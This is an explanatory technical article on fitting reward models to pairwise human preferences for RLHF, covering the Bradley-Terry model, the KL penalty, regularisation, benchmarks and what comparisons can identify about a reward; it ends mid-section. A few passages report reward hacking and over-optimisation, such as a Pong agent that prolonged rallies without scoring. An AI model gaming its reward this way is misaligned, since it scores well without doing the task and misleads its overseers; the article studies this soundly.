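# Reward modelling from pairwise preferences and its identifiability in language model alignment

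## From human comparisons to a tuned language model

Reward modelling from pairwise preferences is a method of training a language model on human judgements. Developers show people two answers to the same request and record which one they prefer. They fit a reward model, a function that gives any answer a single numerical score, to many such choices. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The full procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is one of the main techniques of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and is used mainly for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an answer is clear, tactful or useful.

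Annotators report only which answer they prefer, so the score behind each preference must be inferred using a statistical model of how people choose. The comparisons reveal some features of the score but not others, however many people take part. Statisticians call this the problem of identifiability, and it matters here because the language model is then tuned as if the inferred score were correct.

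### Prompts, responses and policies

A prompt, written $x$, is the input to a language model: a question or an instruction, perhaps with an earlier conversation attached. A response, $y$, is the whole text that the model returns. The model produces this text in small steps. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one); the software draws a token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a complete response of $m$ tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step:

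$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi(y_j\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}).$$

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, a policy is a rule for choosing actions in each situation. A language model is a policy if we treat the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. For each prompt $x$, it gives a probability distribution $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ over responses. Training moves probability from some responses to others.

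### Why people compare answers

Before collecting comparisons, developers usually train the model to imitate good answers written by people, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, note that good demonstrations are expensive and that there is rarely one correct text for qualities such as tone or politeness. Choosing between two drafts is often much easier than writing the ideal one. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests an apology, an explanation and a new date. The other tells the student to use being busy as an excuse and adds that professors have to deal with it. Most people could pick the better response without being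 able to describe a perfect one.

Developers could also ask annotators to score each answer out of seven, which seems to give more information than a choice between two answers, but annotators do not share a scale, and one person's five may be another's three. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reported that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. To remove the effect of human inconsistency, the researchers also had a program with access to the true reward supply either exact totals or comparisons, and fitted a reward function to each. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely that exact totals were hard to predict. On Atari video games, neither kind of data was consistently better. Comparisons are therefore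 preferable mostly because people find them easier to make reliably, and less because of any general statistical advantage.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that their trained annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The theory therefore uses a preference probability, the chance that a person who sees two responses to a prompt picks the first, instead of assuming that one response always wins.

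### The two stages

The process starts from a language model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. This model becomes the reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

In the first stage, developers collect comparisons and fit the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for this and used some 33,000 prompts. To save time, they had each contractor rank four to nine responses to a prompt, then split the ranking into all its pairs, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer, which outputs token probabilities, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. Training adjusts the network so that preferred responses tend to receive higher numbers than rejected ones. Developers usually relate these numbers to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of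 preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the first response's reward minus the second's.

The second stage needs prompts but no further human judgements. The language model responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards responses with high scores. The traditional choice of algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. The aim is to find the policy that solves

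$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The outer average runs over prompts drawn from a distribution $\rho$, and the inner one over responses that the policy $\pi$ itself produces, so the first term is the average reward that the policy earns. The second term is the KL penalty. It contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

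$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the tuned policy puts more probability on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The positive number $\beta$ is the penalty per unit of divergence.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the prompt about the professor's email had only three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 1 and 0, and the reference policy produced each a third of the time. The table compares three policies.

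| Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (reference) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.50 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 1.48 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.89 |

With a strong penalty, the mixed policy does best, followed by leaving the model unchanged and then always answering A. With a weak penalty, always answering A does best.

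*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for including the penalty, even though A has the highest reward. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response. It also keeps the policy close to the sort of text on which the reward model was fitted, since nobody has checked the scores of responses far outside that range. Ouyang and colleagues likewise added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the score from an imperfect reward model keeps rising after the responses stop getting better.

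Developers can repeat the two stages, collecting new comparisons of the tuned model's responses and fitting a new reward model. Ouyang and colleagues did this to a limited extent, but most of their comparisons came from models that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning.

### Origins

In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a method for ranking items that judges had compared only in pairs. The Elo system in chess is closely related and uses the difference between two ratings to predict the chance that one player beats the other. Psychologists used similar models to study how people tell stimuli apart, and other researchers later used them to study how travellers choose between modes of urban transport, as Zeng and colleagues recount. Christiano and colleagues brought the idea to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. Their contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video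 clips of simulated robots or Atari games and chose the better clip. With about 700 comparisons, the method performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on a set of simulated robotics tasks. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took them less than an hour, without writing a formula for a backflip.

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language, collecting 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Human judges preferred the summaries of their model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%. Part of the gain came from the tuned models having learned to write longer summaries. Two years later Ouyang and colleagues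 applied the same steps to requests that customers had sent to OpenAI's models. The resulting model, InstructGPT, made the method famous. Annotators preferred the responses of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The researchers said they had fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own annotators and themselves, and made no claim about human values in general.

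### Where developers still use preference rewards

Human preference is no longer the only common source of reward, nor the largest. For many tasks a program can grade the response, for instance by running tests on code or checking the final number in a calculation. For others, a grader uses a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. By November 2026, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) described reinforcement learning on such rewards as a standard stage of training. Its experiments used no KL penalty. When a program does the grading, one of the two reasons for the penalty no longer applies, because there is no fitted score that could fail on unfamiliar text.

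Language model training still uses preference-trained rewards alongside automatically checked ones. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the technical report on an open model from NVIDIA, describes a main stage of reinforcement learning that uses automatically checked rewards across many kinds of task, and a separate stage for software engineering. RLHF follows as its own stage, to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. This is one developer's recipe, but the division follows from the tasks, because a test suite can establish that code runs but not whether an explanation suits the person who asked for it.

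Reward models have changed more in form than in purpose. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), on a smaller model in the same family, describes a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes out an assessment before giving its verdict. Its training data include votes from LMArena, a public website where people compare responses from different models, along with a preference dataset called HelpSteer3 and synthetic safety examples. NVIDIA's researchers cite several studies in which generative reward models handled new material better than Bradley-Terry models and reduced the risk of reward hacking, where a policy finds ways to score well without being good. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also relies on comparisons, using a language model to judge pairs of responses when a task has no checkable answer. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses,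 this takes a lot of computation, and the researchers also tried a lighter version that compares every response with one randomly chosen response. A generative judge may well make better use of human choices than a model that outputs a single number, but to the extent that those choices are its only evidence of what people want, it is subject to the same limits on what they can reveal.

### What it means for a reward to be identifiable

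Suppose people stand back to back in pairs, and someone records how many centimetres taller one is than the other. Anna is 4 cm taller than Ben, and Ben is 7 cm taller than Clara. These differences don't determine anyone's height, because they would be the same if all three people were 10 cm taller. Comparing more pairs or measuring the differences more precisely would not help, but measuring one person's height directly would determine all three.

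A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. The back-to-back list identifies only differences in height. Similarly, under the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons identify only differences between rewards, as Liu and colleagues point out. Researchers therefore choose a zero point by convention, since the data don't determine a true level. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to an average of zero, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

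The comparison with heights overstates how much information preference data contain. A person with a ruler reads off a difference in centimetres, but an annotator only picks a response. Developers have to infer the size of the difference from how often people pick one response over the other, and that inference depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption. Whether the assumption holds is a separate question. If half the annotators want brevity and the other half want detail, there may be no single reward function that reproduces their choices, though the fitting procedure will still return reward values.

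Even when the reward differences are identifiable and the model is right, estimates of them can still be imprecise, because a real dataset is finite and a few tens of thousands of prompts cover very little of what people might ask. More data of the same kind reduces this error, but it does not make an unidentifiable quantity identifiable or correct a wrong model.

Whether the remaining error matters for the policy depends on how the reward is used. Someone lining people up by height for a photograph needs only the differences, while a carpenter fitting a door needs the heights themselves. For a language model, it depends on which responses the error affects and how hard the tuning pushes towards them. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward only to comparisons from the start of training, and let the policy optimise it as its behaviour changed. On the video game Pong,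 the fitted reward captured part of the true one. The resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

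## How a reward model is fitted to comparisons

Developers fit a reward model by looking for the rewards that make the annotators' choices most probable. This requires a rule that turns two rewards into a preference probability, usually the Bradley-Terry model.

### From rewards to choices

For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the model sets

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

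The left-hand side is the preference probability. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and its input here is the margin, the difference between the two rewards. A margin of 0 gives 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. The odds that the first response is preferred are $e$ to the power of the margin, so each extra unit of margin multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

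The formula follows from an account of choice known as random utility, which Zeng and colleagues describe. When an annotator reads response $i$, its appeal is $u_i=r_i+\epsilon_i$, the reward plus a random term, and the annotator picks the response with the greater appeal. Suppose that the random terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a value below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. To find the probability that the first response wins, take each value $t$ that $u_1$ could have, multiply its density by the chance that $u_2$ is smaller, and add up the results:

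$$P(u_1>u_2)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-(t-r_1)}\,e^{-e^{-(t-r_1)}}\,e^{-e^{-(t-r_2)}}\,dt=e^{r_1}\int_0^\infty e^{-(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})s}\,ds=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}.$$

The middle step substitutes $s=e^{-t}$.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, treat the random term as an annotator's personal bias, so each person's choice is fixed and the randomness comes from which person the developers ask. The same formula can also describe one person whose judgement varies. A preference probability of 80% may therefore mean that four people in five prefer A, or that everyone picks A four times in five. If the random term is Gaussian instead of Gumbel, the result is a similar model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.

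### The loss and its gradient

Suppose there are $n$ comparisons, and in comparison $i$ the annotator preferred $y_{w,i}$ (the winner) to $y_{l,i}$ (the loser). The likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to these choices. Developers take its logarithm, average it and reverse the sign, which gives a loss to minimise:

$$L(\theta)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma(m_i),\qquad m_i=r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})-r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i}).$$

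Here $\theta$ is the set of the reward model's adjustable parameters. A comparison with a margin of 0 contributes a loss of 0.69, the same as assigning each response a probability of one half. A margin of 2 contributes 0.13 if it favours the preferred response and 2.13 if it favours the other.

The gradient shows how the loss changes with the parameters:

$$\nabla L(\theta)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(1-\sigma(m_i)\big)\Big[\nabla r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})-\nabla r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\Big].$$

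The bracket is the direction that raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. The factor in front of it weights the comparison by the probability the model gave to the response the annotator rejected. If the model predicted the annotator's choice with 99% confidence, the weight is 0.01. If it confidently predicted the opposite choice, the weight is close to 1, so a mislabelled comparison has the most influence when the rest of the data contradict it.

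This is a form of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of numerical features $\phi(x,y)$ of each response, $r=\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$. The margin is then $\eta^\top[\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)]$, and, as Liu and colleagues point out in their survey, fitting the reward is logistic regression on the feature differences.

The regression has no constant term, because a constant would mean that annotators favour the response in a given position whatever it contains. Real annotators may do this slightly. In NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, but this may be because stronger language models wrote more of the second responses.

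### The network and one training step

In a modern reward model, a language model supplies the features. It computes a list of numbers at each token of the prompt and response, and the list at the final token reflects the whole text. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, each list has 4,096 entries. A single set of weights, $\eta$, replaces the language model's output layer and turns the final token's list into the reward. Training adjusts the whole network, including the features.

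The shared network makes the method workable with so few comparisons per response. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public arena in which people had compared 130 chatbots 1.7 million times. Each chatbot had appeared in more than 26,000 comparisons on average, and only one score had to be estimated for each. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in a single comparison, which is far too little to estimate a separate score for it. The reward model has to rely on resemblances between texts, so each comparison also changes the scores of responses that nobody has judged.

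In an example training step, the annotator preferred response A to response B. The software joins the prompt to A and runs the text through the network, then does the same for B with the same weights. If the scores are 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, the margin is −0.2, so the model assigns the annotator's choice a probability of 45%, and the loss is 0.80. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in neural networks, finds how each weight affects the two scores. The software then changes every weight slightly to raise A's score relative to B's, in proportion to the 55% probability that the model assigned to B.

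In practice, the software averages the gradient over a batch of comparisons before each update to the reward model's parameters. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used batches of 256 in early experiments and 10,240 in the final runs for the family of open reward models described in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The larger batches did not change final performance but reduced computation by about 35%.

### A worked example

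Consider again the three possible responses to the prompt about the professor's email. Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B and 80 of them choose A. Another 100 compare B with C, and 70 choose B. Nobody compares A with C. If each response has its own freely adjustable score, the log-likelihood is

$$80\log\sigma(m_{AB})+20\log\sigma(-m_{AB})+70\log\sigma(m_{BC})+30\log\sigma(-m_{BC}).$$

Its derivative with respect to $m_{AB}$ is $80-100\,\sigma(m_{AB})$, which is zero when $\sigma(m_{AB})=0.8$. The best fit therefore matches the observed share of choices, and the margin is the logarithm of the observed odds:

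$$m_{AB}=\ln\tfrac{80}{20}=\ln 4=1.39,\qquad m_{BC}=\ln\tfrac{70}{30}=\ln\tfrac73=0.85.$$

If we set C's reward to 0 by convention, B's is 0.85 and A's is 2.23.

Because rewards are single numbers, margins add. The margin between A and C is 1.39 + 0.85 = 2.23 (after rounding), so the model predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time. Equivalently, multiplying odds of 4 to 1 by 7 to 3 gives about 9.3 to 1. The Thurstone model would predict 91%, so the exact shape of the noise has little effect here. The prediction depends much more on the assumption that each response has the same reward in every comparison. If most annotators actually preferred C to A, these 200 comparisons would not show it.

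The fitted model matches the annotator's choice in 150 of the 200 comparisons, or 75%. No other reward function could match more, because the remaining 50 choices went against the majority.

### When one response always wins

Suppose all 100 annotators had chosen A over B. The log-likelihood for this pair is then $100\log\sigma(m_{AB})$, which always rises towards zero as the margin grows, so no finite margin maximises it.

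The same can happen to whole groups of responses. A finite best fit exists exactly when, however we divide the responses into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other at least once. Lester Ford published this condition in 1957, and *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) restates it. Complete separation occurs when some set of scores puts the winner above the loser in every comparison, as *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains. Multiplying those scores by a larger number then always improves the fit.

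This is the normal situation for language models. If each pair of responses goes to one annotator, every record is 1–0, and a large network can often learn to rank the winner higher in every pair. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) gives the example of a player who has won five games out of five. The infinite estimate accurately reflects the likelihood, but it is rarely a satisfactory prediction.

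Regularisation, which adds a preference for moderate values to the loss, gives a finite answer. One method is to add invented data. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) gives every item two fictitious games against an average opponent, one won and one lost. Another method is a ridge penalty, which adds a term to the loss that grows with the squares of the scores. The table shows how a simple version of each method changes the margin between A and B. The invented data are one extra win for each side, and the penalty is half the sum of the squared scores.

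| Choices for A and for B | Plain fit | One invented win each | Ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20 | 1.39 | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| 100 and 0 | infinite | 4.62 | 3.91 |
| 1 and 0 | infinite | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Regularisation hardly changes the margin when there are many comparisons with mixed results. After a single comparison, it largely determines the margin.

Developers can also stop training early. With a record of 100–0, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the margin $m$ is $100(1-\sigma(m))$, which falls from 50 at a margin of 0 to 0.7 at a margin of 5. The margin therefore grows ever more slowly, and its final size depends partly on when training ends. Developers have usually gone through the data only once. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that this is not always best, since eight of the 18 best reward models in its own training experiments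 had gone through the data twice.

Uneven data increase the risk of overfitting. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) describes a case with three options, some of which are rarely compared. The standard loss overfits the rare comparisons, and the policy settles on an option whose true reward is zero. The paper proposes gradually replacing the annotators' all-or-nothing labels with the model's own predicted probabilities, so that pairs with few comparisons have little effect.

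### Rankings, ties and graded labels

Annotators often rank several responses at once. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For a ranking $y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K$, the probability is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

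With the rewards from the worked example, A comes first with probability 0.74 and B then beats C with probability 0.70, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.52. With two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Ouyang and colleagues instead split their rankings into pairs, but pairs from the same ranking are not independent. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in one pass over the data. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch.

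An annotator may also find two responses equally good. A standard extension assumes that annotators name a winner only when the difference in appeal exceeds some threshold $\tau$. The first response then wins with probability $\sigma(m-\tau)$, the second wins with probability $\sigma(-m-\tau)$, and otherwise they tie. With a threshold of 0.5, B would beat C 59% of the time and lose 21% of the time. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports that reward models benefit from this extension, but no human-labelled data with ties was available for its experiments.

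Many datasets leave out ties. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues required annotators to choose the better response unless both were invalid, to make them look harder for differences. The average preference was still zero for 22% of the samples, and the researchers dropped these from training.

Their annotators also recorded whether the chosen response was slightly better, better or much better, which the researchers coded as a strength $s$ of 1, 2 or 3. They compared three ways of using these labels:

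$$-\log\sigma(m),\qquad -\log\sigma(m-s),\qquad -s\log\sigma(m).$$

The plain loss does not use the strength of the preference. The margin loss, from earlier work, favours a wider gap between the rewards when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss treats "much better" as if three annotators had made the same choice. On the RewardBench benchmark, described below, the plain and margin losses both reached 91.5% and the scaled loss 92.7%. This 1.2-point advantage is modest, and with 2,985 test items, each score has an uncertainty of about half a point from item sampling alone.

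The scaled loss also changes what the margins mean. Suppose all 80 annotators who chose A over B called it much better, and the 20 who chose B called it slightly better. The votes for A would have a total weight of 240 against 20 for B, and the fitted margin would be $\ln 12=2.48$ instead of 1.39. The model would predict that A wins 92% of the time, although only 80% of annotators chose it.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) departs further from the standard model by replacing the single reward with a probability distribution over a response's quality. It shows that Bradley-Terry is a special case of this approach. It is unclear whether changing the loss helps in general. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared open reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter base model and found that every version with a modified loss did worse on average than the original.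 They caution that this may not hold for other base models.

### Comparisons or ratings

Developers can also have annotators rate each response separately and train the network to predict the rating, usually by minimising the squared error. For a long time it was hard to tell which method is better, because the available datasets contained either ratings or comparisons, not both. Wang and colleagues collected both for the same prompts and responses, ending up with 7,118 usable pairs, and trained the same 70-billion-parameter language model on each type of data.

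| Training method | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, plain Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7% |

The best version of each method did about equally well. Combining them did slightly better, perhaps because the two kinds of label contain different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators who compared them directly still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

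The methods differ more in what their scores mean. A model trained on ratings from 0 to 4 gives scores in roughly that range, so a developer can discard every response below 3. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed range, so no such cut-off is available. For example, *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that its best model's Bradley-Terry scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7 on the test.

Reward models can also learn from feedback that is neither a rating nor a comparison. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on feedback from ordinary conversations between users and chatbots, without annotated pairs, and these models did about as well as conventional ones.

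### Whether the order of the responses is enough

Sun and colleagues question whether a reward model needs the Bradley-Terry model. A reward model is used to find better responses, so it only has to put responses in the right order. The researchers call this requirement order consistency. Replacing every reward $r$ with $h(r)$, where $h$ is any increasing function, doesn't change which response is best. Predicting which response wins is easier than predicting how often it wins, so a simpler method might be enough.

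Their alternative is to train an ordinary classifier. They split up the pairs, label every preferred response 1 and every rejected response 0, and train the classifier to predict the label from a single response. The classifier's estimate of the log-odds of winning then serves as the reward. Any standard classification method will work, including decision trees, which don't fit easily into the Bradley-Terry set-up.

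The researchers tested this in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and two datasets. They scored each method by having its reward model choose the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry, and their advantage grew as the labels became noisier, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The labels came from existing reward models with added noise instead of human annotators, so the results are better evidence about random errors than about the ways in which people actually disagree.

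One drawback of the classifier is that it can get the pairwise probabilities wrong. In the worked example, A won 80 of its 100 comparisons, B won 90 of 200 and C won 30 of 100. A classifier that learned these rates exactly would assign A, B and C log-odds of 1.39, −0.20 and −0.85. These give the right order, but they imply that A beats B 83% of the time instead of 80%, and that B beats C 66% of the time instead of 70%.

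The classifier can even rank responses in the wrong order when some pairs are compared much more often than others. Suppose 900 annotators had compared A with B, again with 80% choosing A. B would then have won 250 of its 1,000 comparisons, a lower rate than C's 30%, so the classifier would rank C above B even though 70% of annotators preferred B to C. The Bradley-Terry margins would not change, because that model accounts for the opponent's strength. The classifier's scores describe how responses do against randomly chosen opponents, so it is safest when developers pair responses at random.

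Order consistency is not sufficient when the policy has a KL penalty, because the size of the margins also matters. Choosing the best of 500 responses, by contrast, uses only their order. Multiplying the rewards 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example by ten leaves their order unchanged, but under the penalty it has the same effect on the best policy as cutting $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1, which made always answering A the best of the three policies in that example.

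### How well reward models predict choices

The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, which is how often it gives the preferred response the higher score in comparisons it did not see in training. Accuracy depends heavily on the test. The table draws on Skywork-Reward-V2 and compares its 8-billion-parameter model, trained with only the Bradley-Terry loss, with INF-ORM, a strong open 70-billion-parameter model from 2024.

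| Test | What the reward model has to pick out | Chance | INF-ORM | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (2024) | The better of two responses | 50% | 95.1% | 96.4% |
| RM-Bench | The correct response, despite differences in style | 50% | 75.4% | 92.8% |
| RewardBench 2 | Usually the one good response out of four | 25% | 76.5% | 84.1% |
| PPE, human preference | The response that a person chose | 50% | 64.2% | 77.3% |

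The RewardBench figures are mostly of historical interest. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, consider the test no longer relevant for the best models. Many of these models score above 95%, and in some of the mathematics items, differences in formatting reveal which answer is right. Malik and colleagues found that leading models score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

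Reward models are least accurate when the correct answer is whatever a person chose. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on decisive human choices in four domains. A public model predicted 57% to 71% of them and a proprietary one 72% to 88%, in samples of 120 to 376 pairs. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), where the right answer depends on what a particular user wants, no model exceeded 76% in any domain. Higher accuracy figures often come from more uniform labels. *VRM* (2026) reports 89% for a conventional reward model and 92% for a new design on a version of UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labelled.

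Disagreement among people limits how accurate any reward model can be, and the 72.6% agreement that Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 can be used to estimate that limit. If annotators choose independently and a share $p$ of them prefers the first response, two of them agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, while a perfect predictor matches one of them with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger. Average agreement of 72.6% therefore implies a limit between 73% and 84%, depending on how $p$ varies between pairs of responses. The figures for human choices in the table come from other people and other prompts, but 77% may not be far below the limit.

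Recent datasets show much higher agreement, largely because their makers remove disagreements. Agreement is measured with weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. For HelpSteer2-Preference, kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.88 after the researchers kept the three most similar judgements for each task and dropped tasks whose judgements were widely spread or evenly balanced. The 40,476 samples in HelpSteer3-Preference reach 0.89 after similar filtering. The filtered values are a poor measure of how often people agree before filtering.

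Giving annotators detailed guidelines and tools can also improve their labels. In an experiment for Skywork-Reward-V2, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised a reward model's average score by 0.4 points. When annotators also had detailed guidelines, search engines and other tools, the gain was 3.2 points.

Accuracy does not measure whether the margins are the right size. If every reward in the worked example were ten times as large, accuracy would stay at 75%, but the predicted chance that A beats B would rise from 80% to 99.9999%. One part of RewardBench 2 tests margins using questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It checks whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 81% on this part, and the smallest in the family,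 with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 34%.

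## What comparisons can and cannot determine about a reward

Suppose developers could ask an unlimited number of annotators about the three replies to the professor's email, and so knew without sampling error that 80% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C. Even if the random-utility account described people's choices correctly, the developers could not fully determine the reward, because many different reward functions produce the same percentages.

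### Grouping rewards that produce the same data

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe this problem in general terms. They treat a data source as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns the unlimited data it would produce. For pairwise comparisons, $f(r)$ gives the preference probabilities for all pairs. Two reward functions belong to the same group if $f$ returns the same data for both. Skalse et al. call this grouping the invariance partition of $f$. Unlimited data is enough to identify the group that contains the true reward, but not which member of the group it is.

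A use of the reward also has an invariance partition. Let $g$ be the function that takes a reward and returns whatever the developer needs, such as the best response to each prompt. The data are sufficient for this use if

$$f(r)=f(r')\;\Rightarrow\; g(r)=g(r')\qquad\text{for all } r \text{ and } r'.$$

Adding 5 to the rewards of A, B and C changes neither the preference percentages nor which reply is best, so comparisons are enough to choose among the three, but not to decide whether A is good enough to send without a human check. That decision depends on the level of A's reward, which further processing of the data cannot recover, because anything computed from the preference probabilities alone is the same for every set of rewards that produces them.

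### The level of each prompt

Take any function $c(x)$ of the prompt alone and let $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)$. Then

$$r'(x,y_1)-r'(x,y_2)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2),$$

so every preference probability stays the same, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. This is the per-prompt shift.

If the Bradley-Terry model holds and people compare every pair of responses to a prompt, the preference probabilities determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so two rewards $r$ and $r'$ that give the same probabilities also give the same margins between responses. If $y_0$ is a fixed response to prompt $x$, equal margins between $y$ and $y_0$ imply that $r'(x,y)-r(x,y)=r'(x,y_0)-r(x,y_0)$, and the right-hand side depends only on the prompt.

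A trained reward model still assigns some level to each prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested whether these levels mean anything, using 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset, each with four responses that annotators had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models scored the responses, and the researchers kept the top 30% of the whole pool, so the levels affected which responses they selected. The selected responses had an average rating between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection.

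The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This kept the order of responses within each prompt but lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest drop was for a model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which had learned only from pairwise preferences. The average score it gave to each prompt's responses therefore contained information about quality, although the Bradley-Terry loss does not depend on that average.

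This information probably comes from how a network generalises. If it learns from many pairs that false claims lower the reward, it may give every response to a prompt a low score when they all contain false claims. That would be a reasonable guess, but comparisons within prompts could not confirm or correct it.

### Scale and noise

If the random term in each response's appeal is $s$ times as large as the standard Gumbel noise behind the Bradley-Terry formula, the preference probability becomes

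$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{s}\right).$$

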